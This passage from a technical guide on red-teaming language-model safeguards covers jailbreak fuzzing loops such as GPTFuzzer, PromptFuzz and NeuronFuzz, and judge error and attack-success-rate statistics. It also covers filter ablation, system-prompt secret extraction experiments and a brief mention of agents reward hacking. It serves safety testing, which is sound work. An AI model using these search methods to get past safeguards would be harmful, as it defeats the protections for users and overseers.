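Random sampling needs no theory about why a model fails, which makes it a useful check on the tester's assumptions. It can also show how risk rises with the number of attempts, since the tester can plot the share of requests that have failed after 10, 100 or 1,000 tries. (How to calculate with repeated attempts is a matter for the scoring of results.)

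Random sampling can only produce the kinds of changes built into the sampler. One that shuffles letters will never produce a role-play or a translation, however long it runs. Adding more transformations has limited benefit, because the sampler may rarely draw the combination that works. Suppose it draws ordered sequences of three different transformations from a set of seventeen, and only one of the 4,080 possible sequences defeats the system. The tester would need about 12,000 draws for a 95% chance of trying that sequence at least once, and more if it works only on some requests. A knowledgeable person might try it in an afternoon, which is one reason to compare random combinations with expert-built ones.

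### The mutate-and-select loop

Random sampling doesn't build on earlier results, so a variant that almost works, or works on one request in ten, has no effect on the next attempt. Software fuzzing solved this problem long ago. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, keeps any altered input that makes a program take a new path through its code, and then alters it further.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, carried this idea over to chatbots. Their tool alters the framing and leaves the request alone. It works with templates, which are pieces of text with a gap where the seed request goes. (Fuzzing papers call these templates "seeds", which invites confusion with seed requests.) The loop runs as follows:

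1. Fill a pool with templates that people have written.
2. Pick one template from the pool.
3. Have a language model alter it to make a new template.
4. Put the seed request into the gap and send the result to the system under test.
5. Have a judge decide whether the reply counts as a failure of the safeguards.
6. If it does, add the new template to the pool. If not, discard it.
7. Return to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

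Step 3 needs a language model because the random changes that traditional fuzzers make to files would turn a sentence into nonsense. GPTFuzzer alters templates in five ways: writing a new one in a similar style, merging two, adding text, shortening, and rephrasing.

Most of the cleverness lies in step 2. Always choosing the template with the best record wastes the rest of the pool, and choosing at random wastes calls on templates that hardly ever work. A standard compromise, which statisticians call an upper confidence bound, gives each template a score and picks the highest:

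score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the template's average success so far, *N* is the number of rounds, *n* is how often the loop has picked this template, and *c* is a number the tester sets. The second part of the formula is large for templates that the loop has rarely tried. Suppose that after 100 rounds one template has an average success of 0.5 over 40 tries, and another has 0.2 over 3 tries. With *c* at 0.5, their scores are 0.74 and 0.96, so the loop tries the second template next. With *c* at 0.1, the scores are 0.55 and 0.35, so it tries the first.

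Yu and colleagues found that even this rule could keep selecting one successful template and its descendants. They replaced it with a tree search that sometimes returns to an earlier ancestor and reduces the reward for long lines of descent. They compared the selection rules on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, with 100 harmful requests and 50,000 calls for each rule. The table shows ASR by seed request for the single best template and for the best five together, where a request counts as a success if any of the five succeeds.

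| How the loop picks the next template | Best template | Best five templates |
|---|---|---|
| No loop (human-written templates only) | 20% | 47% |
| Each in turn | 29% | 59% |
| At random | 37% | 55% |
| Upper confidence bound | 55% | 81% |
| Tree search | 60% | 87% |

The row without a loop can't be compared fairly with the others, because a budget of 50,000 calls lets the loop try about 500 new templates on all 100 requests. The best of 500 will usually beat the best of the 77 human-written ones, even if nothing guides the search. Comparing random picking with the tree search gives better evidence, since both had the same budget. The best five templates reached 87% with the tree search and 55% with random picking, which suggests that feedback helps a great deal. Variety in the alterations also helped. When the loop could use only one kind of alteration, results ranged from 49% for shortening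 to 72% for merging two templates.

Starting the loop from the best human-written templates saves many calls if the tester has already run all the human-written templates, as a tester with an existing test suite usually has. For 46 of the 100 requests, no human-written template had worked. When the loop started from the five best templates, it succeeded on all 46 and needed about 22 calls for each. When it started from all 77, it succeeded on 43 and averaged about 178 calls. But the average of 22 leaves out the 7,700 prompts (77 templates with 100 requests) that the team had to send to find the best five. With those included, the two approaches need roughly the same number of calls.

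Even when the loop started only from templates that had failed on every request, it succeeded on 21 of the 46 requests within 500 calls each. Training a model to refuse a known template may therefore not make it refuse variants of that template, and a tester who deletes failed templates may lose good starting points.

*GPTFUZZER* spends its calls on whatever templates it starts with. Yu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *PROMPTFUZZ*, added a preparation stage and applied the loop to prompt injection (in NIST's broader sense, which includes instructions typed by the user). The tool first gives each starting prompt an equal, small share of the budget, alters the prompt in every available way, and tests the results against several defences. It then ranks the prompts and the kinds of alteration by success rate, and spends most of the budget on the best. Within two hours, prompts from the tool reached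 seventh place among more than 4,000 accounts in a public prompt-injection competition.

The preparation stage produces a grid that helps with testing defences, but the ranking averages away much of its information. For example, with four defences, a prompt that always gets past one and never past the others scores 25%, and so does a prompt that gets past each of them a quarter of the time. The first result shows a specific hole in one defence, while the second shows a partial weakness in all four. A tester who wants to know which protection prevents which failure needs the full grid as well as the ranking.

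PromptFuzz also reports training GPT-3.5-turbo on the injections its tool had found. The retrained model resisted injections better, but the tool could still produce highly effective attacks against it. This test is stricter than the retests in the moderation studies because the search could adapt to the retrained model.

### When nearly every variant fails

This kind of loop needs successes to learn from. Suppose a well-protected model refuses 999 out of 1,000 variants. The judge marks all 999 as failures without indicating which ones came close, so the loop discards them and returns to its original templates. In practice, it becomes random sampling.

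Testing a template on many requests gives a finer score than pass or fail, without access to the model's internals. When GPTFuzzer tries a template on 100 requests, the template's score is the share that succeed. GPTFuzzer can then choose a template that works on eight requests over one that works on two. But each score takes 100 calls, and a template that fails on all 100 requests still scores zero.

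*NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, August 2026) instead calculates the score from activity inside the model. Earlier research had found that small groups of neurons respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. NeuronFuzz records the activity of such a group while the model reads the prompt, and a simple classifier converts it into a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how strongly the model registers harmful intent. If two variants are both refused but score 0.95 and 0.60, the loop keeps the one with the lower score and alters it further, so it can make progress through a long series of refusals. This also saves time, because the model doesn't have to write a reply to every intermediate variant.

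Jailbreak templates have a recognisable style, and a classifier might learn to detect that style instead of the harmful request, in which case the score would measure the wrong thing. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues trained the classifier on pairs of prompts with the same template, one containing a harmful request and the other a harmless one. They also repeated the training on many random samples of the data and kept only the neurons that pointed consistently in the same direction.

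On the five models whose internals it could read, NeuronFuzz found jailbreaks for 76% to 100% of its targets, up to 48 percentage points more than the methods it was compared with. On six proprietary models it had never examined, the best templates succeeded 44.1% of the time on average, and at least one of the best five succeeded in 60% of cases. A continuous score therefore helps even against a closed system, provided the tester has an open model on which to develop the templates.

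A low score alone doesn't show that the safeguards failed, because the model may have stopped detecting harmful intent only because the variant no longer makes sense. The tester still has to obtain a reply and judge it before counting a failure. The score also reflects only the model, so it doesn't help the tester find variants that get past a separate input filter. If that filter produces a confidence score, the developer can use it in the same way during testing. Users could do the same if they saw the score, which is a reason not to show it to them.

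Graded feedback doesn't stop a guided loop from clustering around its first successes, and may make the clustering worse by revealing each small improvement. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that GPTFuzzer's templates often share expressions and structures with the human-written ones, and that new patterns are hard to find. The tool also never changes the seed request, so a keyword filter might catch many of its variants regardless of the template.

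Testers can limit the clustering by running a separate loop for each category of a taxonomy, each with its own share of the query budget. An early success with role-play then doesn't use up the calls meant for encoding. Recording the parent of every new template also helps, because forty successful templates with a common ancestor may all stop working after a single fix, while three unrelated ones may need three separate fixes.

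## Scoring replies and counting failures

A judge labels each reply as a failure or not, and the tester then turns thousands of labels into an attack success rate (ASR). A judge's mistakes can make one system look safer than another when it isn't, and the same labels can give an ASR of 21% or 75% depending on the formula.

### How a judge labels a reply

The judge receives the reply with the seed request instead of the variant, because the variant may disguise what the attacker wanted. Some judges score the reply on a rubric, and a threshold turns the score into a label.

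The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which typically looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a failure. It always gives the same reply the same label, but it can't distinguish a harmful answer from nonsense, so a reply that misinterprets the request looks like a safeguard failure. It also misses a reply that opens with an apology and then answers in full. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compare 19 attacks and 15 defences and note that such judges often make mistakes.

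A classifier trained on labelled replies handles a wider range of wording, but its labels become unreliable when a reply looks unlike anything in its training data. In a jailbreak study, Huang and colleagues found that their classifier flagged replies containing only the special markers for an unknown word or the end of a text, and they had to filter those replies out.

A model judge is an LLM with written instructions for deciding whether a reply serves the harmful goal. It can follow an argument and detect a useless answer, but it has biases. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) collects several from earlier work. Some model judges favour text from their own model. Invented but confident answers can fool commonly used judges. A keyword rule and a GPT-4 judge both often marked Claude 2.1's safe replies as harmful because it had an unusual way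 of responding, an error that was rare with other models. Luo and Han conclude that no strategy, including a majority vote among several judges, clearly matches human judgement best.

Every judge also needs someone to define what counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had written from AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political category, one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Without any jailbreak, 31% to 52% of the 160 requests "succeeded", depending on the model. A judge that checks only whether the model complied would correctly count many of these replies as compliant, but the resulting success rate would be a poor measure of safety.

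### How judge errors distort a rate

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it labels as failures, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly labels as failures. If α is the real share of failures, the tester can expect to measure:

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two systems that each fail half the time. The judge labels 80% of replies correctly on both, but the measured ASR is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of real failures in the first system and wrongly flags 16% of the other replies, while in the second it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, and a tester who checked only its overall accuracy would have missed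 the problem.

The distortion is worse when real failures are rare, as they should be behind good filters. In a made-up example, a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies. A system that fails 10% of the time then has a measured ASR of 13.5%. If a new filter cuts the real rate to 1%, the measured rate falls only to 5.9%, and most of the flagged replies are false alarms. The filter appears to have removed 57% of the failures when it actually removed 90%.

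A tester who knows both error rates can work backwards:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

At low rates, a small error in the false positive rate can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the false positive rate in the example is 5.5%, the estimate drops from 1% to 0.4%. The error rates also have to come from a sample that people have labelled, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting them separately for each system and attack method. They should also be reported separately for each filter configuration, because a filter that rewrites prompts may change the length or style of the replies, and judges may be more or less accurate on the changed replies.

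### How much the labels and replies vary

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the noise in their study of seven safeguards more thoroughly than most. Their judge was a language model that scored replies on a rubric at temperature 0. They sent it 6,474 pairs of identical texts. The score differed in 17.6% of the pairs, and the label changed between failure and non-failure in 4.7%, so two filters that let through the same reply could receive different results. To prevent this, Alotaibi and Ahmed judged each distinct reply five times and applied the majority label wherever that reply appeared.

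The judge also refused to label 240 of 8,003 replies, presumably because it was trained to avoid harmful material. These replies weren't a random sample. A second judge from another developer labelled all 240 and classed 167 (70%) as failures of the safeguards. A program that recorded every missing label as "no failure" would have understated the ASR of the main attack by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. The ASR for the strongest safeguard, a guard model, would not have changed, because that filter blocked nearly everything before it reached the judge. The program would therefore have understated the guard model's advantage over the others. Testers should count the judge's refusals separately and send those replies to another judge or a person.

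The model under test was noisy too. It used greedy decoding (the same as temperature 0), so identical prompts should have produced identical replies. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated 700 prompts, 6.3% of the replies changed. The typical changed pair matched for 448 characters, then split into two different but coherent continuations. When two words are almost equally likely, tiny rounding differences decide between them, and the rounding depends on which other prompts the computer is processing in the same batch.

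Comparing different judges is a harder test than running one judge repeatedly. On samples of 120 replies, the two model judges gave the same label 78% to 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.33 to 0.59. High raw agreement may mean only that most replies were easy to label. A second, better-protected model refused almost everything, so raw agreement rose above 90%, but kappa stayed between 0.43 and 0.52.

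One of the two researchers then labelled 618 replies without seeing the judge's labels. On the 341 replies where the judge's five votes had split, the researcher agreed with the majority 56% of the time, no better than chance. On 80 replies where the votes were unanimous, they agreed 79% of the time. The researcher also found more failures than the judge, 494 against 402. These are one person's labels on a sample chosen to include the hardest cases, so they don't give the judge's error rate on ordinary replies. Replacing the judge's labels with the researcher's raised the ASR by at most 6 points for any safeguard. A change of that size can't explain the drop from 74% to 3% with the guard model, but it can make a difference of a few points between two weaker filters uncertain.

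### Findings that do not survive checking

With AI agents, which use tools such as email and files, the judge is often a rule that flags suspicious actions. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, by then an old model, and kept two counts. A "finding" was any run that triggered a security rule. A "verified attack" required an injected instruction in material from an untrusted source, followed immediately by a dangerous action that succeeded. If the agent deleted a file for an unrelated reason, that could be a finding but not a verified attack.

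| Test run | Findings | Verified attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Search with bonus points for attack-like behaviour | 18 | 0 |
| Prompts aimed at particular tools | 13 | 1 |
| Longer run with an enhanced agent | 26 | 5 |
| Run with the simplest record of past states and a filter on | 10 | 6 |

Bhatt and colleagues put false positives at 70% to 90% of findings, though in the last run they were only 40%. The runs differed in length and other settings, so the methods can't be ranked fairly from the table. Ranking them by number of findings would have been a mistake, because the search with bonus points produced more findings than the run with aimed prompts, but all of the search's findings were false.

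Guided searches are especially prone to this. The mutate-and-select loop keeps whatever the judge marks as a success, so if the judge wrongly counts certain replies as successes, the loop can fill the pool with variants that produce those replies. A second judge that was not used in the search should check the final variants.

Random seeds were as much of a problem as false positives. Bhatt and colleagues ran two versions of the search with the same five seeds. The detailed version produced 16, 0, 1, 4 and 2 findings, and the simple one produced 2, 0, 1, 3 and 3. The averages were 4.6 and 1.8, but the whole difference came from the first seed. Without it, both versions average 1.75. Most of the study's other experiments used only that first seed.

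### Four kinds of attack success rate

Even if every label is right, "attack success rate" can refer to at least four calculations, which Luo and Han list together. In the formulas below, *S* is the number of seed requests, *N* is the number of attempts at each, *V* is the number of variants of each, and *y* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over seed requests and, in the first formula, also over attempts. "Max" is 1 if at least one of the results is 1.

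ASR averaged over attempts = Σ y(s, r) / (S × N)

ASR within N attempts = Σ max over r of y(s, r) / S

ASR over any of V variants = Σ max over t of y(s, t) / S

ASR at a fixed query budget = Σ max over t and r of y(s, t, r) / S, where V × N equals the budget

In the last version, an attack with more variants repeats each one fewer times, so it gains no advantage just from having a longer list. With a budget of 36 calls per request, an attack with four variants can try each one nine times, and an attack with nine variants can try each one four times.

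The following invented results show how much the four rates can differ. The tester tried each variant twice, and each cell lists the results in order.

| Seed request | Paraphrase | Translation | Change of format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Averaged over all 24 attempts, the ASR is 21%. If a request counts as a success when either of two attempts at the translation works, the ASR is 50% (requests A and B). If it counts when the first attempt at any of the three variants works, the ASR is also 50%, but the successful requests are B and C. If it counts when any of its six calls works, the ASR is 75%.

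Real tests show the same effect. Luo and Han included unmodified requests as a baseline at each budget, so only the number of tries changed. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that succeeded at least once.

| Calls per request | Average of six models | Vicuna | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.67 | 58 | 5 |
| 15 | 30.00 | 83 | 5 |
| 36 | 34.33 | 94 | 6 |
| 80 | 36.83 | 98 | 9 |

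One attack, I-GCG, averaged 31% with 15 calls, one point more than plain requests with the same number of calls. The gain looks like more than eight points if the plain requests are limited to five calls.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a more extreme mismatch in the study by Huang and colleagues, which reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival called GCG. The new attack left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. It drew 392 replies, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, got a single reply. With 392 independent tries, a request that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%, so the two percentages can't show which attack is better. A fairer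 test would have given GCG 392 chances as well, using the intermediate strings it had already computed.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated 160 plain requests 50 times each on Llama 2 7B Chat and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model, under a different judge, and most had stayed below 60%. This suggests that many elaborate jailbreaks do no better than repeating a plain request. But Luo and Han repeated plain requests up to 80 times on a Llama 2 model and succeeded on only 9%. They used a temperature of 1, while Chouldechova and colleagues used 2.0. The 160 requests also included some for dating tips. Repetition may be a strong or weak attack, depending on the settings and the requests, so a tester has to measure it each time.

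Press reports mix these rates. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* covers a 2025 competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, a success rate of 3.4%. It also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, which must use a different denominator. On a selected set of attacks, the rate was 20% to 60% with one query and close to 100% after ten. All these figures can be correct, but they suggest very different levels of danger.

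### How risk grows with repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With *p* at 1% and *N* at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, the 63% mentioned earlier. Using a measured average for *p* usually overestimates how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed, because some requests are much easier than others.

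Suppose half the requests have a 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt and the other half have no chance. The average is still 1%. Within 100 attempts, each vulnerable request has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, chance of succeeding at least once, so the overall rate is 43%. In the most uneven case, one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, so further attempts don't raise the overall rate.

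| Attempts per request (invented systems, all with a 1% average) | Every request at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0 | One in a hundred always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 1% |

These systems look identical after one attempt, but they need different fixes. In the last one, the developer can look for what the vulnerable requests have in common. In the first, no particular kind of request needs fixing, and limiting the number of attempts may help more.

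This also explains an odd result from Chouldechova and colleagues. On two Llama 2 models, raising the temperature kept the success rate of a single attempt near 20%, except at the highest settings, but increased the success rate within 49 attempts. At higher temperatures, many easy requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly balanced out in the average, but repeated attempts could now succeed on more requests.

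VentureBeat reports measured attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. In coding tasks, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63.0% within 100. With 4.7% as the starting rate, the formula gives 38% within 10 attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% within 100, which is far too high. Uneven difficulty probably explains the gap, although the attacks were adaptive, so later attempts weren't simple repeats of the first. VentureBeat also notes that Anthropic reports attack success over many attempts while OpenAI reports resistance to a single one, so their published figures aren't directly comparable.

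Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests by a company that specialises in them, shows that failures were still counted in different ways in December 2026. For chemical and biological misuse, it gives the chance of success within one attempt. For reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, it gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. For a public attack competition in November 2026, it gives the share of attempts that succeeded, which was 157,308 of 5.7 million (2.8%). Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once.

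For indirect prompt injection, the tracker measures how often at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. iAfrica reports rates ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the 15 attacks differ from one another, so this rate is closer to the ASR over any of *V* variants than to the ASR over repeats of one prompt.

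A reader can't convert these figures into a rate per attack. If all 15 attacks worked equally well in every situation and independently of each other, Gemini's 2.3% would mean about 0.16% per attack. If instead every attack worked in the same 2.3% of situations and none worked in the rest, the average per attack would be 2.3%. The same reasoning gives a range of 17% to 94% for Nemotron. The ranking of the two models is clear, but Gemini's 2.3% within 15 attacks isn't comparable with the 1.4% that GPT-6.2 Astra scored for chemical misuse within a single attempt.

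### How certain a measured rate is

A tester sees only a sample of the possible attempts, so the measured rate will differ somewhat from the true one. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. For a measured rate p̂ from *n* independent attempts, a common approximation is:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n)

With 100 failures in 1,000 attempts, the interval runs from 8.1% to 11.9%. The formula works poorly when there are few failures, and statistical software offers better methods for those cases, such as Wilson's interval.

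The word "independent" matters more than the choice of method. Suppose the 1,000 attempts are 20 repeats of each of 50 seed requests. If the first few attempts at a request succeed, the rest probably will too, so they add little information about other requests. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if attempts at the same request are no more alike than attempts at different ones, and 1 if they always agree. With *m* repeats of each request, the design effect is:

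design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent attempts. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 attempts are as informative as about 95 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 4% and 16%. Using the same 1,000 calls for 500 seed requests with two attempts each would reduce the design effect to 1.5 and narrow the interval to about 7.7% to 12.3%. Repeats are still necessary to measure how reliably a particular request fails, but adding requests narrows the interval much more than repeating the same ones.

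The correlation can be large in practice. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked an undefended model with the same 100 requests in three separate runs and reported an ASR of 74%, with an interval of 69% to 79%. That matches the interval for 300 independent attempts. But the average correlation between pairs of runs was 0.62, which gives a design effect of 2.24 and an interval of about 67% to 81%. The narrower interval is reasonable if the conclusion is only about those 100 requests, but the wider one is safer for harmful requests in general.

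Variants cause the same problem as repeats, since twenty paraphrases of one request shouldn't be counted as twenty independent requests. A simple precaution is to calculate one score for each seed request and base the interval on those scores.

When a test finds no failures at all, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean perfect safety. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be and still leave at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately:

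upper 95% bound ≈ 3 / n

After 300 independent attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%. By this rule, the upper bound is 0.06% for the study mentioned earlier that recorded no leaks in 5,000 attacks on a multi-layer defence. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries would have a 45% chance of at least one success.

The upper bound on the failure rate rises if attempts are correlated or the judge misses failures. If the 300 clean attempts were ten repeats of each of 30 requests, and repeats always gave the same result, the bound would be 3/30, or 10%. If the judge catches only 70% of real failures, the bound for *n* independent attempts becomes about 4.3/*n*.

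The bound also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. If 300 paraphrases all fail, that doesn't limit how often translations succeed. The rule fits an adaptive attacker even less well, because each attempt builds on the previous ones and the chance of success can rise. VentureBeat reports that 200 adaptive attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 all failed when it was operating a computer with extended thinking. That is good evidence that the model resists that particular attacker, but putting 200 into the formula wouldn't give a valid bound for a different one.

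## Testing one filter at a time

A failure rate measures a whole system, including all its filters and the model's own refusals. To find out what one filter contributes, a tester keeps the seed requests, the variants and the judge the same and changes only that filter. The tester can do this in four ways.

| Design | What the tester compares | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The model alone, and the model with the filter | What the filter stops when no other filter is on |
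| Removal (ablation) | The full system, and the same system without the filter | What the filter stops that the rest of the system would miss |
| Threshold sweep | One filter at stricter and looser settings | How many false refusals it takes to stop more attacks |
| Replacement | Two filters in the same position | Which filter stops more attacks for the same number of false refusals |

### Adding a filter and removing it

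Addition and removal may sound like one test run in opposite directions, but they can give very different answers because filters overlap. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model answers 40 of 100 harmful requests. Filter A alone would stop 30 of those 40, filter B alone would stop 28, and 26 requests are on both lists. Adding A to the bare model cuts the failures from 40 to 10. With both filters on, 8 failures remain, and removing A raises that to 12. Filter A therefore prevents 30 failures in the addition test and 4 in the removal test. A developer choosing a first filter needs the 30, while a developer thinking of switching A off to save money needs the 4. (When filters depend on each other, removal can show the larger effect.)

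*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* includes both tests of one output filter. The researchers gave a chatbot a system prompt containing three secrets: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. An attacker model tried to extract them. It wrote ten prompts a round and used the five most successful to write the next ones. It drew on more than 40 strategies, such as impersonating someone in authority or presenting the request as a coding task. Every attack was a single message from the user, so the results don't cover instructions hidden in documents or attacks spread over a conversation. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off.

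In the addition test, the output filter looks indispensable. With no defence, the chatbot had revealed everything by round 9. With only the output filter, it leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. It also leaked nothing in three more runs with every defence on. The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the figure for each configuration.

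By contrast, the removal test alone might suggest that the output filter protects little more than the chatbot's name. Without the filter, the layered system produced the 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks mentioned earlier, but none of them exposed a secret. The scoring program gives 0.30 points for each secret it finds, and the worst leak scored 0.10, which is the score for the chatbot's name or for two short passages from its instructions. The remaining defences protected all three secrets throughout the test, even though each defence had failed within 2,770 attacks when used alone.

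The perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. The filter blocks replies that contain text from the system prompt, and the scoring program counts a leak only if it finds such text. A secret in encoded or reworded form could get past the filter and would not count as a leak, as the paper acknowledges. The runs therefore show that the filter reliably stops exact copies, but the 3/*n* bound doesn't cover other ways of getting a secret out. Against some of the other defences, the attacker learned about the secrets without the model ever stating them, by watching how its refusals changed. The researchers don't report how many harmless replies the filter blocked. Six of the seven work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

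Addition tests are a quick way to find filters that do very little. When Alotaibi and Ahmed added their seven safeguards to the same model one at a time, five left the ASR by attempts inside the undefended model's 95% confidence interval.

A filter can make a system less safe. In *SoK*, a review of prompt security that also reports new experiments, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested RPO, a defence that adds automatically optimised safety text to the prompt. On five open-weight models, RPO raised the ASR by attempts from 37.9% to 41.2%. It turned 17.7% of the outcomes from safe to harmful, so it must also have turned about 14.5% from harmful to safe. When a different judge labelled the replies, RPO had no clear effect overall.

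Counting the changes in each direction also helps reveal noise. GradSafe, another defence, is designed only to detect and block harmful prompts. But on plain harmful requests, 6.6% of the replies that Hong and colleagues compared were safe without GradSafe and harmful with it. Blocking can't cause such a change, so the model's replies or the judge's labels probably varied between runs. GradSafe's measured benefit under attack was only 1.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.2). That interval accounts for the choice of prompts but not for variation between runs.

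### Why a high block rate may prevent little harm

For a system with one input filter, the ASR by attempts is the product of two shares:

ASR = (requests admitted ÷ requests sent) × (harmful answers ÷ requests admitted)

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, call the two parts "boundary-pass" (the share of requests that get past the filter) and "conversion" (the share of those that the model answers harmfully). The block rate measures only the filter's part. An output filter would add a third factor, the share of harmful answers that it lets through.

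Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, recorded enough detail to separate the two parts. Jev is a model that answers a developer's question with a probability, and here the question was whether a prompt was harmful. It filtered prompts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, and blocked any that it scored at 0.50 or more. The test used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 450 prompts from XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts that can sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. For each prompt, the researchers logged whether the input filter blocked it, the model refused it, an output filter blocked the reply, or the user received an answer.

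Without the Jev filter, the model answered 349 of the 520 AdvBench prompts. With the filter on, it answered 2, and the filter blocked 517. The researchers saved the model's reply to every prompt, including the blocked ones, so we can work out how many of the 517 the model would have refused anyway.

| Prompts | Blocked, but the model would have answered | Blocked, and the model would have refused | Admitted and answered | Admitted and refused |
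|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, harmful (520) | 347 | 170 | 2 | 1 |
| XSTest, unsafe (200) | 163 | 18 | 15 | 4 |
| XSTest, harmless (250) | 24 | 0 | 223 | 3 |

On AdvBench, a third of the blocks changed nothing, because the model would have refused those 170 prompts itself. On the unsafe XSTest prompts, the filter admitted 19 of 200 (9.5%), and the model answered 15 of those 19 (79%). The formula multiplies these two shares to give 7.5%, the share of unsafe prompts that were both admitted and answered. Jev also blocked 24 harmless prompts in the same log, and the model would have answered all of them.

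To produce a table like this, the tester has to record whether the filter would block each prompt, but send every prompt to the model anyway. In an ordinary test, blocked prompts never reach the model. Sending them is safe in a test environment, and the only calls added to a test of the model alone are those to the filter.

A prompt counted as "answered" in this study if the reply contained none of 14 refusal phrases. One of the researchers read 40 of the bare model's answers to harmful prompts and found harmful content in 34. The prompts were plain requests with no jailbreak, so the results don't show how well Jev would detect disguised requests.

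The conversion rate has to be measured on the requests that the filter admits, and the unfiltered model's failure rate is a poor substitute. Xin and colleagues tested CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as coding tasks, on Mistral 7B. Without a filter, the attack worked on 42% of the harmful requests. OpenAI's moderation filter, checking both prompts and replies, let 64% of the attempts through. Multiplying the two percentages gives an ASR of 27%, but this is only right if the filter is equally likely to stop attempts that would have worked and attempts that would have failed. The published percentages are consistent with any ASR from 6%, if the filter stopped as many successful attempts as it could, to 42%, if it stopped only failed ones.

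Changing the model behind a filter can also change how effective the filter appears. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports tests of two guard models, each in front of different target models. One guard, WildGuard, blocked 100 of 100 harmful requests in one input channel and none in a channel that it didn't cover. These block rates were the same for every target because the guard reads only the input. One target, InternVL3-8B, refused most of the requests on its own, so attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time even in the channel that WildGuard didn't cover. Another, Pixtral-12B, refused only 14 of 100 on its own, and the gap in WildGuard's coverage raised the attack success rate by 45 percentage points. A tester who used only InternVL3-8B could easily have missed the gap.

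### Moving the threshold

Many filters give each prompt a score and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests. In a threshold sweep, the tester moves the threshold in small steps and measures the rates of missed attacks and false refusals at each step. Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve of the filter's possible tradeoffs, and a better filter has a curve closer to zero on both axes.

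A sweep needs few calls. Cognetti and Krishnamachari saved one reply and one Jev score for each prompt, then calculated what would have happened at every threshold without running the model again. They used the same prompts and replies for every setting, so random variation in the model's answers couldn't distort the comparison. This works because Jev only blocks or admits prompts. A filter that rewrites prompts would change the replies, so the tester would have to collect new ones for each setting.

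| Jev's threshold | Unsafe XSTest prompts answered | All harmful prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 89.0% | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.765 | 14.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
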